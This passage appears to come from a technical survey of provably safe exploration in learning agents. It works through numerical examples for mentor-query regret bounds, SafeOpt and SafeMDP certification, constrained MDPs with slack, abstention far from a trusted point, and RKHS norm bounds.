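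The number of wrong proposals depends on how many answers the default learner receives. Because the random queries are a fair sample of the steps, a learner that makes at most d mistakes on a sample of k steps makes at most dT/k mistakes in expectation over all T steps. For the 1,024 thresholds of the earlier sections, d is 10. With a million steps and about 31,600 random queries, the learner makes at most about 316 wrong proposals in expectation, even if an adversary picks every input. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.001, the total loss is at most 0.32 expected catastrophes when L is 1 and at most 0.032 when L is 0.1.

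A smaller ε makes each mistake less harmful but makes more inputs unfamiliar, so the proof also has to bound the number of queries from step 4. When the default learner proposes the wrong action, the agent may ask about an input within ε of one it already knows. There are at most as many of these queries as wrong proposals. The remaining stored inputs with the same answer lie more than ε apart, so only a limited number fit into the space. With ε at 0.001, at most 1,000 fit between 0 and 1 for each action. In the example, this brings the total to about 34,000 queries in a million steps, nearly all of them random.

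In n dimensions, the number of inputs that fit grows like (D/ε)^n, where D is the greatest distance between any two inputs. The guarantee therefore requires many mentor queries in high dimensions.

### Smoothness without a simple policy class

Local generalization does not protect an agent if nothing limits the number of mistakes. In Theorem 4.1, Plaut and colleagues prove that when the mentor may follow any policy, every agent whose number of queries grows sublinearly has worst-case regret that grows without limit. This holds even if the inputs are uniformly random between 0 and 1, the payoffs never change and the mentor never errs.

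The construction resembles Theorem E.3. With a million steps, 1,000 queries and L = 1, it works as follows.

1. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into f = 31,600 equal sections, and toss a coin in each to decide which of two actions is right there.
2. Make the right action perfectly safe throughout its section. Make the wrong action perfectly safe at both edges, with a payoff that falls in a straight line to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. A graph of either action's payoff looks like a saw with some of its teeth missing.
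3. Local generalization holds, because the cost of the wrong action at any input is L times the distance to the nearest edge, and any input with a different answer lies beyond an edge.
4. A query in one section reveals nothing about the others. The agent has to guess in at least 30,600 sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time.

Each wrong action adds an average catastrophe risk of L/(4f), or about 0.0008%. But the agent takes a wrong action on about 484,000 steps, so the risks add up to 3.8 expected catastrophes, and the chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is about 2%.

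Ignoring the few sections that the agent has checked, the total is about LT/(8f), where f is the number of sections and T is the number of steps. If f equalled T, the total would stay at L/8 however long the run. Plaut and colleagues therefore choose f between the number of queries and the number of steps, as in Theorem E.3. They set f to √(Tq), where q is the expected number of queries, so the regret grows at least like L√(T/q). If the number of queries grows sublinearly in T, the regret has no upper limit and the worst-case probability of catastrophe goes to 1.

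A policy class that can assign either action to each of 31,600 sections has a VC dimension of at least 31,600. The construction needs more sections as the horizon grows, so no class with a fixed VC dimension contains all these policies at every horizon. The bound multiplies the number of mistakes by the harm each one does, so it is small only if the problem limits both. In Theorem E.3, the policy class is simple, but a single mistake is fatal. Here the agent makes half a million mistakes, each almost harmless.

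### Thresholds against an adversary

A mentor and local generalization can together make a problem with possible catastrophes easier than the same problem without them. In standard online learning, the adversary's halving attack makes a learner of thresholds keep making mistakes forever, and every mistake counts in full. Under local generalization, each mistake does less harm than the one before, because the inputs keep getting closer to the threshold, where the two actions are almost equally safe.

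In Appendix D, Plaut and colleagues use this in a separate algorithm for inputs on a line, all of which an adversary may choose.

1. The agent divides the line into buckets of length 1/g, for a number g that it fixes in advance.
2. It asks the mentor about the first input in each bucket and copies the answer for later inputs in the same bucket.
3. After T/g steps have used a bucket, the agent splits it in half. If a half contains no earlier query, the agent asks again when the next input lands there.

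A mistake can happen only in a bucket that contains the threshold. At most one bucket of each size contains it, and at most T/g steps use that bucket. The loss per mistake is at most L/g in a full-sized bucket, L/(2g) after one split, L/(4g) after two, and so on. These bounds sum to less than 2L/g, and multiplying by the T/g steps per bucket gives a total loss below 2LT/g².

The general theorem covers any mentor whose policy divides the line into at most K stretches with one action each. It bounds the loss by 2LKT/g² and the number of queries by (D + 4)g. A threshold policy has two stretches, so with a million steps, inputs between 0 and 1, and g = 10,000, the agent loses at most 0.04L and makes at most 50,000 queries. If g grows faster than √T but more slowly than T, the loss goes to zero and the number of queries stays sublinear in T.

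Intervals have at most three stretches, so the class that leads to near-certain catastrophe in Theorem E.3 is also learnable here, with a loss of at most 0.06L for the same g. The proof works only in one dimension. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an agent can handle every class of finite VC dimension when an adversary chooses the exact inputs.

### What the bounds mean at realistic horizons

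The main theorem applies in any number of dimensions, to policy classes with finite Littlestone dimension d, or with finite VC dimension d if the inputs are σ-smooth. In the 2026 version, Theorem 6, Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Up to constant factors, the regret is then at most

L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

and the expected number of queries is at most

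T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + D^n),

where the 1/σ terms drop out in the Littlestone case. The first expression goes to zero as T grows, and the second grows more slowly than T, so the agent matches the mentor's safety in the limit and becomes self-sufficient. How soon it does so depends on n. The table leaves out the factors in parentheses and the constant L.

| Dimensions (n) | ε at T = 1,000,000 | Queries at T = 1,000,000 | Regret factor at T = 1,000,000 | Steps until the regret factor is 0.01 |
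|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 0.03 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.10 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 530,000 | 0.53 | 10^44 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 930,000 | 0.93 | 10^404 |

At one decision per second, 10^8 steps take about three years and 10^12 take about 32,000 years. In ten dimensions, extending the run from 10^6 steps to 10^12 only lowers the regret factor from 0.53 to 0.28.

The omitted factors weaken the guarantee further. For intervals with uniformly random inputs, d log T + 1/σ is about 29 at a million steps. With L = 1, the regret bound becomes 0.9 expected catastrophes in one dimension and 15 in ten dimensions. The agent would need nearly three quadrillion steps to reduce the one-dimensional bound to 0.01, which would take more than 80 million years at one decision per second.

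The query bound has a similar problem. The greatest distance within a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 is √10, so D^n is 100,000, and the bound far exceeds the number of steps. This is partly because the proof is loose, but any agent that relies on stored examples needs many of them in ten dimensions. A ball of radius 0.28 fills less than a hundred-thousandth of that cube, so the agent needs more than 100,000 stored answers before every point is within that distance of one. In one dimension, 500 answers are enough, because each covers a stretch of length 0.002.

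These are worst-case upper bounds, so a real agent might do much better, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The guarantee can be useful for an agent with one or two well-chosen inputs, a small L and a very long run, but for an agent that sees raw camera images, with thousands of dimensions, it rules out almost nothing at any horizon the agent could reach.

Comparing the two papers shows that an operator can increase safety by making more queries. For T steps in n dimensions, the settings in the 2025 paper give on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) queries and a regret factor of T^(−1/(2n+1)). With a million steps in one dimension, that is 100,000 queries and a factor of 0.01, compared with 32,000 and 0.03 under the other paper's settings. In ten dimensions, it is about 720,000 queries and a factor of 0.52, so the extra queries add almost no safety.

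The agent also has to know T in advance. Plaut and colleagues mention that the standard doubling trick removes this requirement. The agent plans for a short run, then restarts with a plan for one twice as long, and so on. This trick preserves sublinear regret in ordinary online learning, but it cannot preserve a vanishing total. If the mentor is perfectly safe, later good behavior never cancels the risk from the first short runs. The bounds for the successive runs add up to a finite constant, so the expected number of catastrophes stays bounded but does not go to zero.

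### Decision processes with traps

The 2025 model compares the agent and the mentor on the inputs that the agent meets, which is a problem for real agents. If the agent drives into a swamp, the model compares its performance with how well the mentor would do from inside the swamp. The model also rewards only safety, so an agent that achieves nothing can score perfectly. Plaut and colleagues ended that paper with the open problem of whether an agent that gets only one attempt, in a world with irreversible actions, can keep both its regret in reward and its queries sublinear.

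Their 2026 paper answers yes, with the same algorithm. The setting is a Markov decision process in which some states may be impossible to leave and nobody resets the agent. Regret is now measured by comparing the agent's path with the mentor's path from the same start. Local generalization now applies to where actions lead. If the agent in state s copies the mentor's action from s′, the probability of landing in any set of next states changes by at most L times the distance between s and s′. The rewards lie between 0 and 1 and need not be smooth.

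The proof uses the fact that the agent never sees the payoffs, so the bound R on its catastrophe regret holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization.

1. Pick any set of states for each step, and define the payoff of an action as the probability that the next state falls in that set. This payoff satisfies local generalization because the transitions do.
2. The bound R therefore applies to it, although landing in the set may have nothing to do with catastrophe.
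3. It follows that, at every step and for every set of states, the mentor's chance of being in the set exceeds the agent's by at most R. If the mentor is certain to be in heaven, the agent is there with probability at least 1 − R.
4. Being in worse states than the mentor thus costs the agent at most R per step, or TR over the run. Taking a different action from the mentor's costs at most 1 each time, which adds no more than the number of mistakes.

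For the 1,024 thresholds with L = 0.01, R is about 0.003 over a million steps. The agent's total reward then falls short of the mentor's by at most about 3,500, while a perfect mentor could earn a million. In general, Theorem 10 shows that the regret is at most of order L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ). Dividing this bound by T gives the regret factor from the table, so the dimension slows the agent's progress toward the mentor's reward as much as its progress toward safety.

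The need to know T is more serious here. With the doubling trick, the agent may have a fixed chance of falling into a trap during its first short runs, which reduces its expected later reward by a fixed fraction. The regret bound would then no longer be sublinear.

In a decision process, σ-smoothness is also an assumption about the environment, because the agent's actions determine its inputs. If an action always leads to the same state, that state must have probability at least σ under the baseline distribution, so there can be at most 1/σ such states. A machine that moves predictably through a continuous range of positions violates this assumption. The theorem then requires a policy class with finite Littlestone dimension, which excludes even a continuum of thresholds.

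### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use and acknowledge that its bounds are barely sublinear when the dimension n is large. This dependence on dimension may not be specific to safety. They point out that in 2012 Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent for infinite-state problems where every error is recoverable. The bounds are weak partly because the agent starts with an empty memory and learns only from queries. An initial set of recorded mentor decisions could spare it from having to query across the whole space, though the records would have to cover the situations it later meets.

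The proof also requires exact distances. If the oracle reports that an input lies within ε of a known one when it is far away, the agent follows an unchecked proposal, and the limit of Lε no longer applies to that step. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

Another condition is full observability, which means the input has to contain everything that affects the risk, apart from chance. If a car's sensors do not register ice, a dry road and an icy one can look identical, and the mentor's answer for one is little guide to the other. The agent must also know a policy class that contains the mentor's policy, but the mentor is a person whose decisions may not follow any rule the designers thought of.

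Even with a known policy class, the computation may be too slow. The concrete algorithm replaces the class with a finite list of representative policies and keeps a weight for each. For a class of VC dimension 2 and a million steps, the proof's bound allows up to 1.7 quadrillion policies on the list. Researchers have found ways to avoid such lists in standard online learning, and Plaut and colleagues hope to adapt those methods. They also leave open how an agent could learn cautiously without a mentor, perhaps from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people do after food poisoning.

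## Starting from a known safe set

Asking for help works only if a capable mentor is available whenever the agent meets something unfamiliar. Another approach replaces the mentor with the assumptions that the designers know at least one safe option at the start (the safe seed set) and that safety changes at a bounded rate from one option to the next. The agent can then work outward from the seed set in small steps, as a doctor adjusts a treatment that the patient already tolerates.

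### Certifying neighbors

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turns this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. The agent repeatedly chooses from a finite list of options, such as the settings of a medical device. Each option has a fixed value that measures both how safe and how good it is, and the agent gets a noisy measurement of that value by trying the option. The agent is looking for the option with the highest value, but it must never try one whose value is below a given limit.

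1. From its measurements so far, the agent computes a range that very probably contains the value of each option (the next section explains how).
2. It takes the bottom of the range for an option that it has already certified as safe and subtracts L times the distance to a neighbor. If the result is not below the limit, it certifies the neighbor too.
3. Among the certified options, it picks out those that might be the best and those where a high but plausible reading would certify something new.
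4. It tries the most uncertain of these and updates its ranges.

Suppose the options are points on a line, the limit is 0 and L is 2, so the value can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. The seed is x = 0, where the agent measures a value of 1. The value cannot drop below 0 within 0.5 of the seed, so the agent certifies every point in that range. It then tries x = 0.4 and measures 0.6. This certifies every point within 0.3 of x = 0.4, which extends the certified range to x = 0.7.

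If the true value is 1 − x and the agent always measures at the edge, it certifies everything up to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, approaching the true boundary at 1. If its readings are accurate only to within 0.1, it has to subtract 0.1 from each reading and never certifies anything past 0.9.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never tries an unsafe option, however long it runs. This is the first of the three promises in the opening section. It requires no mentor, but the agent must be able to measure a safety value while it is still safe. If the only feedback is whether a catastrophe has happened, every safe option gives the same feedback, and the agent cannot tell how close it is to an unsafe one.

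Some applications do provide such a value. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal cord injuries, where a weak response indicated a bad and often painful electrode configuration. SafeOpt explored a large part of the configurations it could reach safely, while a standard algorithm without the safety rule soon chose an unsafe one.

The proof also requires a correct L. Suppose the value in the example actually falls by 5 per unit. It reaches the limit at x = 0.2, so the points between 0.2 and 0.5 are unsafe even though the agent has certified them, and its measurement at 0.4 is a violation. A wrong L can also lead to a violation after safe early measurements. If the value declines slowly to 0.6 at x = 0.4 and then falls by 5 per unit, it reaches the limit at 0.52, inside the certified range that ends at 0.7.

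Setting L too high is safe but can stop the agent from exploring. With L = 20, the first reading certifies only the points within 0.05 of the seed. If the options are 0.1 apart, the agent stays at the seed forever.

Even with the right L, the agent may miss the best options. Suppose the safe range ends at 1 and a second, much better range begins at 1.2. The distance a reading certifies never extends past the nearest unsafe point, so the agent cannot jump over the gap. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm with the same measurement error could certify anything beyond the region that this step-by-step expansion can reach. SafeOpt is therefore guaranteed only to find a nearly optimal option within that region, and it would miss a better therapy that lies beyond a band of painful settings.

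### Being able to return

SafeOpt can try any certified option at any time, but a robot has to travel from one place to the next and may not be able to get back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts SafeOpt to this case as SafeMDP. The agent knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. It may enter a new state only if all of the following hold:

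- The Lipschitz bound certifies the state as safe.
- The agent can get there in one step from a state that it has already approved.
- From there, it can return to the approved states without passing through an uncertified one.

Similarly, the agent must be able to move between any two seed states without leaving the seed. A single safe state where the agent can stay put is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP then never enters an unsafe state, and it explores the whole region that satisfies the three conditions, up to its measurement accuracy.

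Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover, using a real height map of a 120-by-70-meter area of Mars. The area had a hill that the rover could not climb and a crater that it could enter but not leave. The rover could handle slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety limit at 25. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return condition never attempted a steep slope but soon got stuck with no safe way to its next target. A version that checked for a way back but ignored the slopes drove across the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe climb.

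The experiment used narrower uncertainty ranges than the proof requires, so it did not test the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues chose these ranges to make each iteration safe, not the whole run. If each iteration carried an independent 1% risk of failure, for example, the chance of at least one failure in 525 iterations would be 99.5%.

The return condition rules out every irreversible move, whether or not it is harmful. The crater floor may be flat and scientifically interesting, but SafeMDP will never go there. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent cannot come back from either place. If the agent could also wait at the start, SafeMDP would keep it there forever, and it would reach neither heaven nor hell.

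A moving system can satisfy its constraints now and still be certain to violate them later. A car that travels at 20 meters per second and brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs 25 meters to stop, so if it is 20 meters from a wall, it will certainly crash. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes the states that satisfy the constraints now from the smaller set in which the agent's policy will keep satisfying them. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) notes that ending the experiment just before the crash does not help, so every policy the agent tries while learning has to be safe indefinitely.

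SafeMDP can check for a way back because each action always leads to a known state. If the rover's wheels sometimes slip, a planned return path may not work.

### Paying for exploration with slack

In a constrained MDP, the agent does not know where its actions lead, and it starts from a safe policy instead of a set of safe states. The designers supply this policy, whose expected cost per episode is below the limit. The difference between the limit and that expected cost is the policy's slack, which the agent uses up by occasionally trying something that might exceed the limit.

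The algorithm in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* does this with a biased coin. Before each episode, it picks a promising new policy and computes the highest expected cost that this policy could plausibly have. It then runs either the new policy or the known safe one. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, state the rule for the coin. With a single constraint, the chance of running the new policy is

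(α − β) / (w − β),

where α is the limit, β is the known policy's cost and w is the highest plausible cost of the new one. If w is already within the limit, the agent simply runs the new policy. Otherwise, the coin makes the average cost of the two policies at most α. The table shows the result for a limit of 1.

| Cost of the known policy (β) | Highest plausible cost of the new policy (w) | Share of episodes for the new policy |
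|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 1 (no slack) | 10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | no upper limit | 0% |

More slack allows more exploration. As the agent gathers data, w usually falls, so the agent can run the new policy more often. If costs have no upper limit, the agent can never justify trying a policy it knows nothing about.

Resets matter for the same reason. If the loss per step is at most 1, a ten-step episode can lose at most 10 before the environment starts afresh. Without resets, the agent could enter a trap and keep incurring losses for the rest of its run. If a million steps remain, w is a million, and the chance of trying the new policy falls to about one in two million.

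In Liu and colleagues' method, the agent instead starts by running only the known policy, until the highest plausible cost of that policy is no more than halfway between its true cost and the limit. After that, the agent chooses the policy with the highest plausible reward among those whose highest plausible cost is within the limit. When the slack is small, the bound on the length of the first phase grows with the inverse square of the slack, so halving the slack can quadruple the number of episodes.

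Zuo and Stradi's algorithm can start from a known policy with little slack. It first uses that policy to search for one with more slack, then uses the new policy in its place. Suppose the known policy has a slack of 0.01 and another has a slack of 0.5. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, the regret bound is 100,000 for the coin method and 2,200 for Zuo and Stradi's algorithm. They also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence on the two slacks by more than logarithmic factors.

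None of this bounds the number of catastrophes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is limited to 1% per episode, and the known policy does nothing and carries no risk. The rule then lets the agent spend 1% of episodes running a policy that may be certain to cause a catastrophe. Over 10,000 episodes, the agent can cause 100 catastrophes in expectation and still have "zero violation".

A stricter limit does not solve the problem. To keep the expected total at one catastrophe in 10,000 episodes, the limit has to be 0.01% per episode. No policy can have more slack than that, because its chance of catastrophe cannot be negative. The main term of the regret bound is the square root of the number of episodes, divided by the slack, so it is at least a million, or 100 per episode. The agent may be safe, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will learn anything useful.

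### Abstaining far from a trusted point

Liaw and Plaut remove the upper limit on costs and require no slack. Their agent either commits to a policy from earlier training or abstains and earns zero. The origin of the input space represents familiar situations, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The expected reward for committing is positive at the origin and changes by at most L per unit of distance. All inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

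Two impossibility theorems show how much caution the agent needs and what caution cannot achieve. Theorem 4.1 considers an agent that always commits on the first step, as standard algorithms do when they begin by trying every action once. If the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, some reward function gives this agent infinite expected regret.

The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is an example. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − |x|. The agent has about a 0.6% chance of losing more than 100 and about a 0.06% chance of losing more than 1,000. Losses ten times larger are only ten times rarer, so each tenfold range of losses adds about the same amount to the expected loss. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the expected loss is infinite. Neither waiting a fixed number of steps before the first commit nor committing with a fixed probability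 helps.

Theorem 4.2 describes a case in which caution also fails. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin, where T is the number of steps, and the agent is in one of two worlds that look the same at the origin. Committing always earns 1 in the good world, but earns 1 − LT at this distance in the bad one. With T = 1,000 and L = 1, a single commit in the bad world loses 999, while abstaining throughout the good world gives up 1,000. Abstaining reveals nothing, so the agent can learn which world it is in only by committing. If both worlds are equally likely, its expected regret is at least about 500 whatever it does. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, because a known safe point doesn't help when all the inputs are too far from it.

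Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works between these extremes.

1. It draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and abstains outside it.
2. It divides the ball into small cubes, called bins, with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions.
3. When an input lands in a bin, the agent commits, unless it has already ruled the bin out.
4. It rules a bin out for good when the average reward there is so low that neither noise nor variation within the bin could explain it.

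For a million steps in one dimension, the radius is 13.8 and each bin is 0.01 wide, so there are about 2,760 bins. The bins at the edge can extend slightly beyond the ball, but the loss from any commit is at most about 13.8 times L.

Inside the ball, this agent commits until the evidence has shown harm, whereas SafeOpt tries an option only after the evidence has shown it to be safe. With Cauchy inputs and the reward 1 − |x|, about 2,560 of the bins are harmful. The agent commits at least once in every bin it visits, and it should visit all of them over a million steps, so it makes more than 2,500 harmful commits. It also needs repeated losses to rule out a mildly harmful bin. If the average reward in a bin is −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, this takes about 115 commits. The number of bins grows with the horizon, so the number of harmful commits has no upper limit.

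Some harm is unavoidable if the agent aims for sublinear regret. Suppose a region inside the ball lies beyond a harmful band, and committing there could be good or bad. An agent that expands step by step, like SafeOpt, never crosses the band. If the region is good and a fixed share of the inputs land there, that agent's regret grows linearly with T. To achieve sublinear regret, an agent has to try the region, which does harm if the region is bad.

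Theorem 5.2 bounds the expected regret, up to constant factors, by

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(ln T),

where σ measures the noise and P(ln T) is the probability that an input lies at least ln T from the origin. The first term covers the harmful commits, and the second covers the reward that the agent may give up by abstaining outside the ball. Both are sublinear for any fixed distribution, but the second can shrink very slowly relative to T. With Cauchy inputs, the agent abstains outside the ball on 4.6% of steps when T is a million and on 2.3% when T is a trillion.

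The bound is also loose at realistic horizons. For a million steps in one dimension, T^(2/3)(ln T)² is about 1.9 million, but an agent that always abstains gives up at most one million. The expression falls below 1% of T only after about two quadrillion steps. In simulations of up to 500,000 steps, the algorithm did well in all four combinations of two input distributions and two reward functions. A standard algorithm did very badly in the one combination where extreme inputs were common and committing on them was harmful.

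The theorem guarantees sublinear regret, and the algorithm never commits far from the trusted point. But the theorem does not guarantee a finite number of bad outcomes in any of the three senses from the opening section. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T, because over a long enough run the agent can make up for any loss. A loss of 13 units is minor for an agent that could earn a million, but if those 13 units represent a fatal crash, later earnings do not repair it.

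Given a longer horizon, the mentored agent in the previous section treats more inputs as unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut's agent instead enlarges its ball, from a radius of 13.8 for a million steps to 27.6 for a trillion, and accepts larger single losses.

### When the seed is wrong or conditions change

Designers usually take the seed from existing practice, such as a treatment that a patient already tolerates, a flat landing site or a policy that has worked well before. The papers on constrained MDPs often suggest a policy of doing nothing. This works for an ad-bidding agent that can stop bidding, but a car on a motorway or a surgical robot during an operation cannot safely do nothing. Liaw and Plaut's agent needs both a trusted point and a safe way to abstain.

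Showing that a seed is safe takes a lot of evidence if the risk is small and the only feedback is whether a catastrophe occurred. To conclude with 95% confidence that a policy causes a catastrophe less than once in a million uses, designers need about three million uses without one. Some established practices have such a record, but a new policy does not, and testing it means taking the risk that the seed was supposed to remove.

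The guarantee of no violations depends on the seed being safe. If designers are 95% sure that it is, setting δ to 0.1% does not make them 99.9% sure that the run will be safe. SafeOpt may try a seed option first, so an unsafe one can cause a violation on the first step. The algorithm also cannot correct such an error, because it assumes from the start that the value of each seed option is at or above the limit. If the readings put a seed option's value below the limit, no possible value is left for that option, and the algorithm has no rule for what to do next.

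More recent methods depend on a seed too. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a set of earlier policies that are safe with some slack, and uses them to prove that the agent always has at least one policy it can certify. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies agents that learn from people's judgments. Each update uses at most half of the safety margin the agent can be confident of, so the agent must start with a margin. The safety guarantee holds over T updates with probability at least 1 − Tδ, so for 99% confidence over 1,000 updates, δ can be at most 0.001%.

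Without a known safe policy, no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and safety in every episode, even in simple problems. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* credits Bernasconi and colleagues with proving this in 2022. An agent that knows only that a safe policy exists can still keep its total violation bounded. Zuo and Stradi give a bound on the order of one over the fourth power of the largest possible slack. Ignoring other factors, the bound is 16 for a slack of 0.5 and 10,000 for a slack of 0.1.

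A seed that was safe at the start may also become unsafe. SafeOpt and SafeMDP never withdraw a certificate, because they assume that safety values are fixed. Suppose a patient's tolerance declines, so the safety value of every setting falls by 0.1 a week. A setting with a value of 0.3 becomes unsafe after three weeks but stays on the certified list. If designers knew the greatest rate of decline, they could let certificates expire, but the agent would then have to keep measuring settings to keep them certified. The results for constrained MDPs allow rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but they don't cover dangers that change over time, because they require costs to come from one fixed distribution and the effects of actions to stay the same.

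The guarantees of SafeOpt and SafeMDP also depend on a value of L that the designers must supply in advance. As Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) note in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, the agent cannot simply estimate L first, because the measurements it would need must already be safe.

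## Bounding the norm of the risk function

SafeOpt needs ranges that very probably contain the safety values of all options, including ones the agent has never tried. Measurements alone cannot provide these ranges, because the safety value could vary arbitrarily between measured points. The proof behind SafeOpt therefore assumes a limit B on the safety function's RKHS norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is. With a smooth kernel, this assumption is stronger than a limit on slope and lets the agent learn much more from each measurement, but nobody has a good way of finding B.

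### What the norm measures

A kernel takes two inputs and returns a number for their similarity. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, the first example in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025). In one common form, it gives two inputs at distance r the similarity exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. Identical inputs have similarity 1, those one length scale apart 0.61, and those three length scales apart about 0.01.

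With one input fixed at z, the kernel traces a smooth bump centered on z. The kernel's function space, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), contains all weighted sums of such bumps, along with the limits of such sums. The weights may be negative. If f is a sum of bumps with weights aᵢ and centers zᵢ, its norm ‖f‖ is given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

A single bump of height 1 has norm 1. Doubling a function doubles its norm.

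Suppose the kernel's length scale is 1 meter, and consider two points 10 centimeters apart. A broad bump with a height of about 1 at both points has a norm of about 1. A function that drops from 1 at one point to −1 at the other needs a norm of at least 20. The function with the smallest norm that does this is the sum of two bumps with weights of about 200 and −200, which nearly cancel. It climbs to about 12 roughly a meter before the drop and sinks to about −12 roughly a meter after it.

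### From measurements to a band

Srinivas and colleagues showed in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) how to turn a norm bound into a band around the unknown function. Most analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms now use a tighter version from Chowdhury and Gopalan's *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017).

1. The agent fits a smooth curve μ(x) to its measurements, using the kernel to decide how much each one says about x.
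2. It computes a number σ(x) that measures how uncertain the fit is at x. With the kernel above, σ(x) is close to 0 where the agent has measured many times and close to 1 far from all its data. It depends on where the agent measured, but not on the readings.
3. Even without noise, the curve would miss the truth in places. This part of the error is at most ‖f‖ · σ(x), and so at most B · σ(x). For exact measurements, as Kanagawa and colleagues explain, σ(x) is the largest error that a function of norm 1 can cause at x.
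4. Noise shifts the curve at x by at most σ(x) times a single number that summarizes all the noise so far. That number is the same for every x.
5. With probability at least 1 − δ, this number stays below a known limit at every step. The proof turns the noise into the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays games that are fair or worse. The chance that the gambler ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the game lasts.

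Adding the two parts of the error gives the band. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every input x and every step t,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))) · σ(x),

where μ, σ and γ refer to the first t − 1 measurements. R is the noise level: large measurement errors must be no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The information gain γ is the most that t − 1 measurements could reveal about the function, wherever the agent took them. *Efficient kernelized bandit algorithms via exploration distributions* (2025), which still assumes a bounded norm, describes it as the kernel's effective dimension. For the squared-exponential kernel in n dimensions, it grows no faster than (ln t)^(n+1), up to a constant.

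Suppose B is 2, R is 0.1, γ is 20 and δ is 1%. The factor in front of σ(x) is then 2.72. If the agent has measured one option 99 times and nothing else, σ is about 0.1 there, and the band extends 0.27 to either side of the curve. One length scale away it extends 2.2, which is no help because a norm of 2 already keeps the function between −2 and 2.

Requiring more confidence increases the factor only slightly. Cutting δ to 0.01% raises it to 2.78, while doubling B raises it to 4.72. The original formula from Srinivas and colleagues has much larger constants. With the same data and γ, its band would extend about 22 to either side, making it 80 times as wide.

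SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the band holding at all inputs and all steps at once. The chance that it ever fails anywhere is δ, so the risk does not build up with each decision. If the band holds, its lower edge never exceeds the true safety value, so an agent with a safe seed and a correct L never certifies an unsafe option. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, the band also remains valid when the agent chooses each measurement based on earlier readings.

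But δ covers only bad luck with the noise. It does not cover the possibility that the true norm is larger than B.

Software computes μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It is tempting to read the band as a statement of belief under that distribution, but the theorem treats the function as fixed and uses the Gaussian process only for the calculation. The two readings even conflict. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a function drawn at random from such a process almost surely has infinite norm, because random draws are rougher than the functions in the kernel's space. (This does not apply to simple cases such as linear functions.)

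### From the norm to a Lipschitz constant

A norm bound also limits how fast the function can change. *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) presents this as a classic result. The proof uses the space's inner product, written ⟨f, g⟩, which works like the dot product of two vectors.

1. In this space, the value of f at x is the inner product of f with the bump centered on x: f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩.
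2. Subtracting the same expression for x′ gives f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, x′)⟩.
3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger in size than the product of the two norms. Therefore |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖k(·, x) − k(·, x′)‖.

The last factor is the distance that the kernel defines between x and x′. Its square is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). So f is Lipschitz continuous in this distance, with constant B.

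For the squared-exponential kernel with length scale ℓ, the kernel distance between two points is at most r/ℓ, where r is the ordinary distance between them. If the safety function has norm at most B, then L = B/ℓ is a valid Lipschitz constant. For example, with a norm bound of 2 and a length scale of 1 meter, the safety value changes by at most 2 per meter.

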